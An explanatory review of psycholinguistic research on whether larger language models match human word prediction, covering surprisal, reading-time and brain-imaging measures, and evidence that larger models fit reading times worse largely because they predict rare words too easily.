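# Does a larger language model predict language more like a human? Parameter count, architecture, training data and input modality

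## How is a language model's likeness to human prediction measured?

A language model is a computer program that estimates the probability of each possible next word from the words before it. People also form expectations about what comes next as they read or listen. After "The children went outside to", nearly every English speaker will think of "play". For more than two decades psycholinguists, who study how the mind handles language, have used language models as stand-ins for these expectations and judged them by how well they account for reading times, brain responses and guesses collected from people. As the models have grown from millions of adjustable weights to hundreds of billions, researchers have asked whether larger models predict language more like people do or less, and the answer depends a good deal on what is being compared.

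### Size, training text and perplexity

Most of the models in this research are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector layer by layer. From the last layer, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights used in these steps are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training on billions of tokens of text adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, with M for million and B for billion.

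Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 32 on some text is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely ones. Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary and are tested on the same text.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, and larger models learn more from it, so size, quantity of training text and perplexity tend to change together. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* that OpenAI's GPT-3 has over 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2-small, much more training data and better perplexity. If one of the two matches human readers more closely, any of these differences could be the reason.

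Model families make the causes easier to separate. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one group built and trained in nearly the same way, such as GPT-2 (124M to 1.5B parameters) or Meta's OPT (125M to 175B). In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) described a family designed for controlled comparison. They trained eight sizes, from 70M to 12B, on the same English text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in all. During training they saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, about every 2.1 billion tokens, with ten more in the first 512 training steps. The family now includes smaller models, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) used ten Pythia models from 14M to 12B.

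With such a family, researchers can compare all the models at the same checkpoint to vary size while holding the training text fixed, or follow one model through its training to vary the amount of text while holding size fixed. The control is good but incomplete, because perplexity and the shape of the network also change with size. The 1B Pythia model has fewer layers than the 410M one (16 against 24) but vectors twice as wide. The parameter count depends on whether it includes the table that stores the vocabulary. The "70M" model has only 19M parameters without that table, and Biderman and colleagues recommend the smaller figure for most analyses. Even at the same size, two runs with different random starting weights and data order yield different models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, and found training highly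 consistent across seeds apart from some outlier runs.

### Surprisal

Most comparisons with human readers rest on a quantity called surprisal. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and a word with probability 1/64 has 6. A text's perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal per token, so a mean of 5 bits gives a perplexity of 32.

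Many models split longer words into several tokens. Researchers add up the tokens' surprisals to get the surprisal of the word. This works because probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. If a word's first token has probability 1/4 and its second, given the first, has probability 1/2, the word has probability 1/8. The tokens' surprisals are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the word's surprisal is 3 bits.

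Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. Hale (2001) proposed this link in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, using a probabilistic grammar rather than a neural network. Hale tested it on the sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". English speakers typically stumble on "fell" because they have taken "raced" for the main verb. In Hale's small grammar, "fell" has a surprisal of 5.9 bits because it rules out the analysis that held nearly all the probability, while no earlier word exceeds 1 bit. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula by treating difficulty as the work of shifting mental resources among the possible readings of a sentence as each new word arrives.

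A simpler alternative to the logarithmic account is that readers guess each word in advance and are delayed by a fixed time when they guess wrong. Average reading time would then be a base time plus (1 − p) times the delay, which is linear in the word's probability p. A drop in probability from 1/100 to 1/10,000 would hardly change reading time, since the guess would almost always be wrong in either case. On the logarithmic account, the same drop adds 6.6 bits of surprisal, more than a drop from certainty to 1/64 adds.

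In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) assumed that readers take in a word fragment by fragment, that the time for each fragment depends on its probability given what came before, and that these times add up. A word's probability is the product of its fragments' probabilities. Under these assumptions, its reading time must be a logarithmic function of its probability, because logarithms turn products into sums. Smith and Levy then found a logarithmic relation in two large sets of reading times, over six orders of magnitude in probability.

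Later studies disagree about the shape of the curve. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), using carefully controlled sentences, found that reading time changed linearly with a word's probability. Shain and colleagues, using six datasets with over 2.2 million data points, found that the logarithm of probability fitted best overall. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2021 result, an eye-movement study by Buggy and colleagues (2026), which found a logarithmic relationship instead. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found that surprisal helped to predict reading times in every language they tested, including Finnish and Korean. On balance, the evidence favours surprisal as the right scale for reading, though Shain and colleagues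 note that it is only one of the things that make a word hard to process.

### Reading times

Researchers cannot observe processing effort directly, so their most common proxy is the time a reader spends on a word. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. The method is inexpensive but imprecise, because the effort of processing one word often lengthens the reading time for the next, an effect called spillover.

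Eye-tracking records more natural behaviour and is less affected by spillover. Its standard measure is gaze duration, or first-pass duration, which is the total time the eyes rest on a word from first landing on it until first leaving it. Some studies also report the duration of the first fixation alone, the total time including later returns, or go-past duration, which runs until the eyes move beyond the word, including any backtracking. Readers skip many words. Wilcox and colleagues counted a skipped word as zero milliseconds, while others drop it from the data.

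In the Maze task, participants build a text by choosing between the true next word and an alternative at each step. Researchers measure how long each choice takes. Participants must understand the sentence so far to choose well, so less processing spills over to later words.

A few English corpora supply most of the data. The figures below come from *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), except those for OneStop and the Maze readers, which come from *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026).

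| Corpus | Text | Method and readers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 13 passages | Self-paced, 35 | 7,188 |
| Natural Stories | 10 stories | Self-paced, 181; Maze, 95 | 10,256 |
| UCL | Isolated sentences | Self-paced, 117; eye-tracking, 48 | 4,957 |
| Dundee | 67 newspaper editorials | Eye-tracking, 10 | 51,501 |
| GECO | A whole novel | Eye-tracking, 14 | 56,441 |
| Provo | 55 short passages | Eye-tracking, 84 | 2,746 |
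| OneStop | 10 articles | Eye-tracking, 180 | 35,181 |

The corpora with the most text tend to have the fewest readers, and Kajikawa and colleagues left out the Dundee corpus partly because it has few readers. Another problem is that a model's training data may include the test texts, which could make its surprisal for their words too low. Shain and colleagues note that all the texts they used are available online, so this may have happened with GPT-3, which was trained on a large crawl of the web.

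### The gain in log-likelihood

A plain correlation between surprisal and reading time would flatter almost any model. Short, common words are quick to read, and they also tend to be predictable. Researchers therefore ask how much surprisal adds once a regression already contains the obvious predictors. Kajikawa and colleagues use a typical version. Their baseline regression predicts the average reading time of word t from its position in the document, its length and frequency, and the length and frequency of the two words before it, which allow for spillover:

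time(t) = b₀ + b₁·position(t) + b₂·length(t) + b₃·frequency(t) + b₄·length(t−1) + b₅·frequency(t−1) + b₆·length(t−2) + b₇·frequency(t−2) + error

The target regression is the baseline plus three further terms:

c₀·surprisal(t) + c₁·surprisal(t−1) + c₂·surprisal(t−2)

Researchers fit both regressions, the baseline and the target, on nine tenths of the data and test them on the remaining tenth. They repeat this with a different tenth each time until every word has been tested. Each regression gives a bell curve of likely reading times for a word, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the curve's height at the observed reading time. The gain in log-likelihood, or ΔLL, is the target's log-likelihood minus the baseline's, averaged over words.

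If both regressions had the same typical error (standard deviation), say 40 milliseconds, the gain for one word would be the baseline's squared error minus the target's, divided by 3,200 (2 × 40²).

| Invented word | Actual time | Baseline predicts | Target predicts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 ms | 260 ms | 290 ms | (1,600 − 100) / 3,200 = 0.47 |
| 2 | 220 ms | 230 ms | 240 ms | (100 − 400) / 3,200 = −0.09 |
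| 3 | 250 ms | 270 ms | 255 ms | (400 − 25) / 3,200 = 0.12 |

The mean ΔLL is about 0.16, so surprisal helped overall, although it made the prediction for the second word worse. If a larger model's surprisals gave a mean of 0.10 on the same words, that model would fit these readers less well, even if it predicted text better. A ΔLL of zero means that surprisal has no dependable relation to reading time beyond what the baseline explains, or at least none that a linear regression can capture. A negative value on held-out data is a sign of overfitting.

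A ΔLL value can be interpreted only alongside the data and baseline used to compute it. Kajikawa and colleagues report a mean per word, while Bu and colleagues report a sum over all test words, which grows with the size of the corpus. Some groups average reading times across readers first, and others keep each person's times and let the regression vary by reader. Differences in baseline matter more. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) includes word length, word position and two eye-movement variables in its baseline, but not word frequency. Rare words generally have high surprisal, so ΔLL measured against this baseline may partly reflect word frequency. Ranking models within one study is therefore safer than comparing ΔLL between studies.

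Researchers compare models by plotting ΔLL against perplexity or parameter count. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues did this for over two dozen models in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that better next-word prediction generally went with a better fit to reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) started from the opposite pattern among larger transformers, where better next-word prediction went with a poorer fit.

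### Guesses and the N400

Psychologists measure how predictable a word is with the cloze task, in which people read the beginning of a sentence and write a continuation. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. In Smith and Levy's example, "play" is the first word in over 90% of continuations of "The children went outside to" but almost never follows "My brother came inside to". Psychologists also collect predictability ratings, for which participants see the word in its sentence and mark on a scale how expected it was.

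Cloze probabilities come directly from people's guesses, but they are imprecise for unlikely words. If 40 people complete a sentence and none of them writes a certain word, its cloze probability is zero, whether its true chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Smith and Levy put the limit of precise measurement at about 5 to 10%. Most of the interesting variation in surprisal lies below that. Writing a continuation at leisure may also draw on different mental processes from reading at speed. On the Provo corpus, which has cloze data for every word, Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted gaze durations significantly better than surprisal computed from the human guesses. A model can therefore predict reading times well without closely matching the continuations people write.

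The N400 is a brain response measured with electroencephalography (EEG), which records small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips, and it dips more when the word's meaning is unexpected. According to *Time is of the Essence*, a review of EEG research on language, Kutas and Hillyard discovered the effect while looking for a different one. Their participants read sentences with ordinary endings, odd endings ("He planted string beans in his car") and senseless endings ("I take my coffee with cream and dog"). The dip was largest for the senseless endings and still present for the odd ones. Researchers can analyze the N400 with the same kind of regression they use for reading times, predicting voltage instead of milliseconds.

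Gaze duration averages under 250 milliseconds, as Michaelov and Levy note, and the N400 occurs between 300 and 500 milliseconds, so the eyes have often left a word before its N400 peaks. There is no strong reason to expect one model to predict both best.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but is slow, because a scan takes about two seconds and the blood responds several seconds after the neurons do. Electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) follow activity from moment to moment, but surgeons have to place them, so the data come from few patients and cover only part of the brain. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that what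 a model learns from fMRI helps it predict ECoG, so the two signals share some information.

With these recordings, researchers usually use the model's internal vectors instead of surprisal. They fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from those vectors. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, which produced some 33,000 time points per voxel. The researchers ran the transcripts through a language model and took the vector for each word from one layer. They resampled the vectors to match the timing of the scans and entered them at delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds to allow for the lag in blood flow. Then they fitted a separate regression for each voxel, keeping the weights small to limit overfitting, and correlated its predictions with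 the voxel's responses to stories not used in the fitting. This correlation, averaged over voxels, is often called a brain score.

In the OPT family, the vectors range from 768 numbers in the 125M model to 12,288 in the 175B model. With four delays, the smallest model has 3,072 predictors and the largest has 49,152, which complicates any comparison between model sizes.

A perfect score is out of reach because brain recordings are noisy: the same person hearing the same story twice gives two different recordings. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could achieve on the data. Antonello and colleagues estimated it from a test story that each participant heard ten times, with the formula

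ceiling = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) × (noise power / signal power))

where N is the number of repetitions, signal power is the part of the response that repeats, and noise power is the part that does not. Suppose, to invent a case, that the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. On a single hearing the ceiling is 1/√11, or 0.30. Averaging ten hearings lifts it to 1/√2, or 0.71. A model that correlates at 0.35 with the averaged response then reaches about half of the attainable correlation. In terms of variance, which depends on the square, it explains only about a quarter of what could be explained, so it matters which of the two a study reports.

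When each person hears a story only once, researchers can estimate the noise ceiling by comparing people. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) correlates one participant's response in a voxel with the average response of the others. This method counts anything peculiar to one brain as noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common estimators mathematically and finds that existing methods set the ceiling too low, each in different settings. One of them, which infers noise from the spread between recordings, is inaccurate when the recordings contain the same signal at different strengths, as recordings from different people generally do. A ceiling that is too low makes a model look closer to perfect than it is. It doesn't change which model scores higher within a voxel,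 because every model's score there is divided by the same ceiling.

### One number or thousands

Surprisal and internal vectors support different tests, whether the human data come from behaviour or the brain. Researchers can regress the N400, a brain response, on surprisal just as they regress gaze duration on it. In these tests, the language model supplies one number per word before any human data are used, and the regression can do little more than rescale it. A good fit means that people generally need more effort to process the words to which the model assigns low probability.

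An encoding model has far more freedom. It fits separate weights to thousands of features for every voxel, and those features may have little to do with the word the language model would predict next. A high brain score shows that some weighted sum of the features follows the brain's response, but the language model's predictions could still be quite unlike a person's. For this reason, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that encoding results are not comparable with surprisal results. They add that vector width is a confounding factor when the models differ in size. When small models do better on reading times and large ones do better on brain scans, the two findings rest on different human data and usually on different kinds of test.

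## Do larger models predict reading times better?

On current evidence, whether larger language models predict reading times better depends on what people were reading as well as on the model. Until about 2020, studies found that models that predicted text better also better predicted how long people spent on each word. When researchers tested the much larger transformers that came next, the smallest model in a family usually fitted reading times best. Recent work has found texts on which larger models fit better.

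### The early studies

Language models in 2018 predicted upcoming words much less well than people do, and psycholinguists did not know whether they could trust results based on such models. In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (2018), Goodkind and Bicknell addressed this concern by comparing seven models trained on the same 0.8 billion words of news. Four were n-gram models, one was a small LSTM, and two were mixtures of the LSTM and the 5-gram model. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads word by word and carries a running summary of the text forward. The gains below are sums over about 290,000 gaze durations from the Dundee corpus.

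| Model | Perplexity | ΔLL |
|---|---|---|
| 2-gram | 291 | 151 |
| 3-gram | 191 | 218 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| Mixture, best weights | 73 | 284 |

A linear fit of ΔLL on perplexity explains 94% of the variation. The LSTM is the one clear exception, since its perplexity is a third lower than the 5-gram model's but its ΔLL is only three points higher. The estimated slowdown per unit of surprisal was the same for the best and worst models, which was reassuring for anyone who had relied on poor models. Still, seven models, three of which contain the same LSTM, are weak evidence for a general law.

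Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more broadly in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension*. They trained 5-gram models, LSTMs, transformers built like GPT-2, and recurrent neural network grammars, which also learn to build a parse tree of each sentence. They trained each kind on four sets of text, ranging from 40,000 sentences to 2 million (42 million tokens). On all three sets of human data (Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories), models with lower perplexity generally gave larger gains in predicting reading times. Because each training set had its own vocabulary, the researchers tested this relation separately for each one. It was statistically significant for three of the four training sets and fell just short for the largest (p = 0.07).

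Models with lower perplexity did not always predict reading times better. On the Dundee corpus, 5-gram models trained on the two smaller sets fitted gaze durations better on average than the neural models, despite having about twice the perplexity.

Neither study changed a neural network's size while holding its architecture and training text fixed. The early positive results came from models that were better because they had a different architecture or more training text.

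### The reversal

The first clear counterexample came from Japanese. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese. For each language, they combined three networks (a large transformer, a small transformer and an LSTM) with three amounts of training text, four stopping points between 100 and 100,000 updates, and three random seeds. The other three models in each language were n-gram models.

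Among the English models, lower perplexity went with better fit to reading times, as expected. The rank correlation between perplexity and ΔLL on the Dundee corpus was −0.87. Among the Japanese models, this pattern held only above a perplexity of 400, where the correlation was −0.68. Below 400 it was +0.53, so lower perplexity went with worse predictions of gaze durations. The best fit came from an LSTM trained on a tenth of the text for 1,000 updates.

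The Japanese dataset had only 6,009 gaze durations, compared with 214,955 in English. Its reading times were also for phrases, which averaged 3.4 tokens, rather than for single words. Readers could therefore easily treat the result as specific to Japanese or to one small dataset.

In earlier work with a colleague, Oh and Schuler (2023) had noticed that GPT-2 Small fitted English reading times best, followed by Medium, Large and XL, the opposite of the expected order. All four models have the same basic design and training text, so neither could explain the order. It stayed the same when the baseline included word frequency and when they used a regression designed to capture spillover more fully. But there were only four models, and nobody had tested the trend for statistical significance.

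Their follow-up, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal the next year. It added five models from the GPT-Neo family (125M to 20B) and eight from OPT (125M to 66B). It used about 385,000 self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and 98,000 go-past durations from Dundee. In all three families and on both corpora, every step up in model size gave a smaller gain in fit to reading times. The relation between perplexity and fit was close to log-linear, so each halving of perplexity reduced the fit by roughly the same amount. Five of the six trends were statistically significant, and the sixth, GPT-2 on Natural Stories, had a p-value of 0.07.

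On the Dundee corpus, part of the decline depended on the regression's separate adjustment for each distinct word, which could absorb some of the error left by a poor surprisal value. These adjustments had to vary more with larger models, and the average prediction error was about the same for large and small models. The log-likelihood still fell with model size because the fitting method penalizes adjustments that vary a lot. When Oh and Schuler removed the adjustments and refitted the regressions, the prediction error generally rose with model size.

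Results are less consistent across model families than across model sizes. At 125M and 350M, the OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of about the same size and also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler attribute this to training data, which they cite as roughly 15 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 180 billion for OPT. The GPT-Neo models were trained on about 247 billion tokens but did no better than OPT. A model with lower perplexity can therefore still fit reading times better when the improvement comes from something other than size.

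Shain and colleagues extended the comparison to GPT-3, which has 175B parameters, more than any model Oh and Schuler tested. On their six English datasets, they compared GPT-2 Small, GPT-J (6B), GPT-3, an n-gram model and a probabilistic grammar. According to Kajikawa and colleagues, GPT-2 Small predicted reading times best. The three transformers differ in training data as well as size, so this is weaker evidence about parameter count than a comparison within one family. It does show that the pattern isn't confined to Natural Stories and Dundee.

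### How fit can rise and then fall

The early and later results are compatible if fit improves with model quality up to a point and then declines. This would happen if readers predict words better than a weak model but worse than a very strong one. Improving a weak model would bring its surprisals closer to readers', but improving it further would move them away again, for example by making rare names more predictable for the model than they are for readers.

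Following models through training gives more direct evidence than comparing finished ones. Michaelov and Levy describe another experiment by Oh and Schuler, in which fit to reading times improved until the models had trained on about 2 billion words and then steadily worsened. Goodkind and Bicknell's models trained on 0.8 billion words, and the largest training set in the 2020 study by Wilcox and colleagues had 42 million tokens, so both would fall in the range where fit was still improving. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT all trained on far more than 2 billion words, which would put them in the range where fit was worsening.

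The turning point varies, though. Kuribayashi and colleagues trained their models on only 146 million tokens of Japanese, and the fit to reading times had already begun to decline. We can't define the turning point by perplexity either, because perplexities aren't comparable between models with different vocabularies.

### Other languages

The broadest test of whether better language models predict reading times better is *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* (Wilcox, Meister and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 104 transformers, eight in each of 13 languages, and tested how well they predicted gaze durations from MECO, an eye-tracking corpus in which people read short encyclopedia-style articles in their own language. Within each language, the models differed only in the amount of training text, which ranged from 1 million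 tokens to the full dataset for that language.

Models that predicted text better also fitted gaze durations better in 11 of the 13 languages, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.98. The relation was not significant in Finnish or German. The regressions added both the surprisal of each word and the model's uncertainty before it, so the gains are not purely due to surprisal. The models differed in the amount of training text but all had six layers, so the study doesn't show whether parameter count matters.

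In the same paper, Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the decline among large models could come from test texts leaking into the training data. They trained extra models with half or all of the MECO texts mixed in. The average gain per word was 0.0183 without the leaked texts, 0.0172 with half of them and 0.0176 with all of them, and the differences were not significant. These models were small, though, and may memorize less than large ones. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which larger models still fitted reading times worse after training on text filtered to exclude the test passages.

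The evidence across languages is more mixed for size itself. *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling* (De Varda and Marelli, 2023) compared how well four multilingual models, with 564M to 4.5B parameters, predicted eye movements in ten languages. The larger models were worse at predicting early measures, which reflect recognizing a word and beginning to fit its meaning into the sentence. But they were better at predicting late measures, which include the time readers spend when they return to a word. This suggests that "reading time" is too coarse a category for judging the effect of size.

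Zhu and colleagues ran the most controlled test outside English. They trained five Chinese models, from 14M to 1.4B parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens and saved 40 checkpoints of each. They tested the models on three Mandarin eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN, in which 30 people read a detective novel; HKP, in which 98 people read news reports; and the Chinese part of MECO, with 39 readers. The table gives the average ΔLL over the later part of training. The values are sums, so they can be compared only within a row.

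| Corpus and measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, first fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| GECO-CN, gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN, total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, first fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| HKP, gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP, total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
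| MECO, first fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| MECO, gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO, total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted better on every measure for the novel, but the largest model fitted worst on every measure for the encyclopedia articles, by a wide margin. The results for the news reports partly match de Varda and Marelli's finding, because going from 14M to 1.4B parameters cut the gain for first fixations by 42% but slightly raised it for total time. The other two corpora don't show this difference between early and late measures.

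Fit to reading times rose and then fell across the training checkpoints. On MECO, the 1.4B model fitted best after only about 0.17 billion tokens, and by the end of training it had lost 76% to 85% of its best gain, depending on the measure. On HKP, its fit to total time peaked at about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure, and then dropped by 24%. On GECO-CN, it was still improving at 13 billion tokens and lost at most 3% after its peak.

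The models and their training were the same for each corpus, so differences in model quality cannot explain why the corpora disagree. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reading material may also explain some of the disagreement among English studies. Genre could explain the difference, since GECO-CN is the only story among their three corpora, but Oh and Schuler found that larger English models fitted worse on Natural Stories, which also consists of stories. This is evidence against the idea that larger models simply suit fiction, although the comparison is loose because the Natural Stories readers pressed a button for each word.

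### Newer English data

OneStop, an English eye-tracking dataset released in 2025, has 360 participants, far more than the older corpora. Kajikawa and colleagues used the 180 who read without special instructions. They found that GPT-2 Medium (355M) consistently predicted reading times better than GPT-2 Small (124M), and noted that this departs from the consensus that the smallest model predicts them best.

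They used the same regression on Brown, Natural Stories and Provo and singled out only OneStop as an exception, so OneStop's texts or readers are a more likely cause than the method. The result compares two adjacent model sizes in one family, so it is not evidence that fit keeps improving up to GPT-2 XL or beyond. It does undermine the common practice of choosing GPT-2 Small by default.

All the corpora so far consist of running text, in which long words, rare words and complicated sentences tend to occur together. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) instead collected self-paced reading times from 475 people for 450 sentences written to vary the material between a subject and its verb. In one set, the simple version begins "The violinist leaves the stage" and a harder version begins "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage". Readers averaged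 490 milliseconds on the verb in the simple version and 583 in the harder one.

Nusbaumer and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Mamba, a newer architecture that compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. Over all words, surprisal correlated with reading time at 0.51 to 0.53 for every model, including the 5-gram models. Almost any model does well on a plain correlation, so the next table shows how much surprisal improved a regression that already included word length and frequency. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics (twice the gain in log-likelihood), listed from the smallest model to the largest.

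| Family and sizes | All words | Main verb only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 124M, 774M, 1.5B | 1,082; 1,257; 1,010 | 27.8; 43.4; 31.7 |
| Pythia: 70M, 1.4B, 12B | 930; 1,165; 1,005 | 25.3; 20.8; 20.3 |
| Mamba: 130M, 1.4B, 2.8B | 1,045; 900; 846 | 23.5; 18.2; 18.7 |

No family's largest model predicted reading times best, either over all words or at the main verb. Over all words, the middle-sized model did best in GPT-2 and Pythia, and the smallest did best in Mamba. At the main verb, the middle-sized model did best in GPT-2, and the smallest did best in Pythia and Mamba. Fit fell with every increase in size only for Mamba over all words and Pythia at the main verb.

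Every model also failed to predict most of the difficulty that the sentences were meant to create. The researchers used Natural Stories to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied that estimate to the new sentences. The estimate was usable for only four models. Readers slowed by 93 milliseconds on the violinist sentence and others like it, but the four models predicted a slowdown of at most 2 milliseconds, and one of them, the 70M Pythia model, predicted a small speed-up. Changing the model's size would do little to close such a gap.

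### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results come from models that are old by 2026 standards. Oh and Schuler's comparison stops at the 66B OPT model because they lacked the computing power to run the 175B one, and Shain and colleagues' comparison stops at GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The 2026 studies use newer human data, but their language models are not much newer. Kajikawa and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, and Nusbaumer and colleagues used GPT-2, Pythia and Mamba models no larger than 12B. Zhu and colleagues trained their own models, but the largest has 1.4B parameters and was trained on about a tenth as much text as Pythia. None of these studies ranks the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026 by their fit to reading times.

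## Why do larger models fit reading times worse?

On most English corpora, larger models fit reading times worse mainly because they assign high probabilities to rare words that still slow readers down. The evidence for this pattern is good, but researchers disagree about why readers find those words less predictable than the models do. Readers may lack the knowledge and memory to predict them, or their eyes may move on before they have made full use of the context. The evidence does not support another explanation, that large models have memorized the test texts.

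### Rare words

The first evidence came from the regressions' errors. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler labelled each word of Natural Stories and Dundee by its part of speech, its place in the sentence structure and whether it belonged to a proper name, then looked for the kinds of word on which errors grew fastest with model size. Proper names ranked in the top two for all three model families on both corpora, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. Readers took longer over these words than the regressions predicted, and the gap grew with model size. The largest model's average surprisal on them was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's.

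Language models predict names easily because the parts of a name occur together. A large model, for example, gives "Presley" a high probability after "Elvis". But people read a name like this more slowly than a common noun such as "singer", possibly because the name brings more associations to mind.

For some function words, the regressions made the opposite error. They predicted reading times that were too long for modal verbs in Natural Stories and conjunctions in Dundee, and the error was greater with larger models. Large and small models gave these words similar surprisals, so the error comes from the regression.

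Suppose the other predictors in a regression predict a reading time of 250 milliseconds for both a rare name and the word "might". A small model gives the name a probability of 1/64, which is a surprisal of 6 bits, and a large model gives it 1/4, or 2 bits. Both models give "might" a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. At first, each bit adds 4 milliseconds to the predicted reading time. The large model's surprisals are lower overall, so a regression fitted to them will compensate by adding more time per bit, say 6 milliseconds.

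| Word | Readers take | Small model, 4 ms per bit | Large model, 4 ms per bit | Large model, 6 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name | 280 ms | 274 ms | 258 ms | 262 ms |
| "might" | 262 ms | 262 ms | 262 ms | 268 ms |

The adjustment brings the predicted reading time for the name a little closer to the true one but makes the prediction for "might" worse. The fit gets worse because the large model lowers the surprisal of some words by a much larger proportion than others. If it had lowered the surprisal of every word by the same proportion, the regression could have undone the change completely.

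Names, nouns and adjectives tend to be rarer than function words, so word frequency might explain the whole pattern. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested this with 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families. They divided the reading times from each of four corpora (Natural Stories, Dundee, GECO and Provo) into fifths by word frequency. On all four, errors rose most steeply with model quality in the rarest fifth, and the difference from the other fifths was statistically significant. As in the earlier study, the predicted reading times for rare words were too short. For more frequent words, they were mainly too long, which the researchers attribute to the larger regression weights.

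Their baseline already included word frequency, so the regression could add time for rare words. In *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount*, Oh and Schuler fitted regressions with surprisals from four Pythia models at five stages of training, then tested them on held-out data from five corpora. Including frequency improved the predictions more when the surprisals came from larger models with more training. But it only partly corrects the problem, because a linear frequency term adds the same time to every word of a given frequency, whether or not a large model predicted that word easily.

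The close link with frequency also suggests that small models may look human-like partly because their surprisal stands in for word frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared surprisal with scores for how novel a metaphor is, rather than with reading times. Surprisal tracked these scores best when it came from the 70M Pythia model after only about 268 million tokens of training. That was also when surprisal was closest to word frequency, and frequency alone tracked the scores better than surprisal from any of the models.

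### The two-billion-token peak

A large model can predict rare words well only if its training text contains enough examples of them. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effect of training from that of size by following the eight original Pythia models as they trained on batches of about 2.1 million tokens. At each checkpoint, they measured how much each model's surprisals improved predictions of self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past durations from Dundee.

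Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 batches, or about two billion tokens. At that point, size had no systematic relation to fit. With further training, every model's fit declined, and the fit of larger models declined more. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse it fitted.

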